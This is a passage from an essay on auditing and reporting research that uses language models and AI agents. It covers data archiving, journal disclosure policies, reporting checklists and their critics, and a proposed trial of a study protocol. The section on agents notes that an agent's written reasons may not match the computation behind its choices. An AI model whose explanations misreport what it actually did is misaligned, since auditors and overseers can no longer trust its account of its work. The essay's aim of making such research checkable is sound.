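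The archive should contain the raw answers, both sets of model labels, the readers' labels, the random seed that selected the sample, the code and the dated decision rules. Argyle and colleagues also ask researchers to summarise the other models, prompts and settings they tried. A link to the service is not enough, because the service may disappear. Dunn and colleagues cite a study of nearly 2,500 online tools for biologists, about a quarter of which had disappeared within roughly a decade.

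### When an agent runs the study

When an agent makes the decisions in a study, checking its final labels covers only part of its work. Dunn and colleagues distinguish an agent's tool calls, which show what it did, from its written reasons, which may not match the computation behind its choices. An auditor should therefore rely on the tool calls.

The team could let the agent explore 10,000 of the speeches, freeze the resulting definition and script, and run them once on the other 90,000. The team would keep the readers' final labels where the agent could not read them. If the team tests the agent on one of its own unpublished projects, each full run counts as one test. Even if the agent reached the right conclusion in all 20 runs, its true failure rate on that project could be as high as 14%.

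Agents are also harder to keep at one version. Dunn and colleagues note that Claude Code gets a new release almost every day, and that users often cannot freeze the software around an agent. A full audit after every release would be impractical, so the team should finish the run quickly and repeat a small set of test tasks afterwards.

Existing checklists cover agents unevenly. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) has items that apply only to agents. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that reporting every prompt may be impractical, and ask instead for source code, configuration files or a structured description. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that two medical guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, have no item for the software around an agent or for models that grade other models' work.

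### What journals require

Most journals now ask authors to disclose whether they used AI. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 journals require disclosure. In *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, which covers orthopaedic and general medical journals, 28 of the 29 journals with a policy require it, but they differ on where the statement should go. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal *JCI Insight* recently began to require a statement in every published paper. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that the statement must name the tools and what they were used for, and that authors should not be penalized for using AI.

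Few journals go further. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found only one journal that required authors to follow a reporting guideline made for AI. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, argues that readers learn from a disclosure that authors used AI, but not what they entered, how they checked the output or what they corrected. Cwik proposes brief records for language polishing and detailed ones for coding or analysis. The speech study would need a detailed record.

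In September 2026, Alvarado and Hufton wrote in *Don't black box your research* that the editors of the journal *Patterns* strongly prefer research with open-source models or, at minimum, results replicated with an open-weight model. The editors do not ban closed models, and they are more flexible about studies of AI's effects on society, where an open model might answer a different question. They are also more likely than editors of other journals to treat a model as part of the data path, because they are mainly interested in methods. The speech team's second set of labels, from Gemma, would meet the minimum if both sets led to the same conclusion.

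### Objections to checklists

Researchers may fill in a form without changing how they work. The longest experience with such forms is with CONSORT, a 25-item checklist for reporting clinical trials. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) cites research that associates journals' endorsement of the checklist with modest to significant improvements in reporting, though many papers still fall short. Better reporting is useful, but it does not necessarily mean that the trials themselves have improved.

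Even a careful answer can leave a problem unsolved. The GUIDE-LLM form in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) records that the number of parameters is missing and that the models behind the API names may change. Readers learn about these limitations but still cannot rerun the study on the same system.

Automation could make it easier to treat checklists as a ritual. *CheckSupport* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model on the user's own computer to choose and complete submission checklists under human supervision. This saves time, but authors who only approve the answers may never think about the questions. A checklist is harder to complete without thought when it requires something that others can verify. For example, authors can easily answer yes to "Did you validate the labels?", but they have to do the work to report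 the number of disagreements in each party and provide the file that contains them.

A deeper objection is that disclosing the use of AI does not make that use responsible. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* criticises GAIDeT, a scheme for declaring which research tasks people have delegated to AI. The essay argues that standard declarations treat AI use as legitimate before anyone has settled whether it is, and hold individuals responsible for systemic problems such as overwork, exploited labour and environmental damage. A comment defending GAIDeT replies that the scheme is meant for keeping records, not for judging whether researchers should use AI.

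The reply is partly right, but it leaves the main point unrefuted. A pre-use audit meets one of the essay's demands, that researchers explain why they trust a black box, and it can lead them to decide not to use the model. It does not weigh the environmental or labour harms. A team could add these to its first step, and the ethics board could consider them, but testing the model on the speeches would not help either of them decide.

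Researchers can also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Binkyte and colleagues cite research in which people who disclosed it lost others' trust. Cwik cites a study of eating-disorder researchers in which only about a third of those who used generative AI reported disclosing it.

Groups with little money struggle most with the cost of an audit. The speech team spends far more on readers than on the model, and a poorer group may not be able to pay for 315 hours of reading. Strict procedures also take time. Zhou and Yu could begin their observation period only after a seventh review, because earlier reviews had found faults in the records. Binkyte and colleagues warn that such records will become an administrative burden unless software captures most of the information automatically.

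Some of the work can be reduced if a study claims less. If a group could manage only 200 final labels, or 50 hours of reading, its interval for the gap would be about 8.5 points either way. It could detect only a large difference, but its result would be valid. A journal that demanded 1,000 labels from everyone, rather than an honest interval, would exclude this group for no good reason. Open-weight models that run on a laptop also help groups with few resources. The experts behind GUIDE-LLM were unevenly spread across the world, so its requirements may not reflect what poorer institutions can manage.

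### Whether protocols improve results

No trial appears to have compared studies that followed a protocol like this with studies that did not. Binkyte and colleagues say their record still needs a study with human reviewers to test whether it is useful. Cwik's framework has not been evaluated empirically. Zhou and Yu had no control group and do not claim that their rules improve research. In *CrossAudit*, Dong and Chen (2026) ran a small trial of AI auditors from two companies, but the blinding failed and the trial did not show that either was better.

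The case for a protocol therefore rests on evidence for its individual steps. There is good evidence that a random sample can correct biased labels and that logs help auditors find flaws in automated studies. But busy researchers may not carry out the steps properly, and the benefit may not justify the time.

A trial could test whether the protocol prevents wrong conclusions. Organisers could give research teams datasets with known answers, assign half the teams at random to follow the protocol, and count the wrong conclusions in each group. Baumann and colleagues found an error rate of about 31% with uncorrected labels from GPT-4o. If the protocol lowered a similar rate to 20%, the trial would need about 240 independent analyses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
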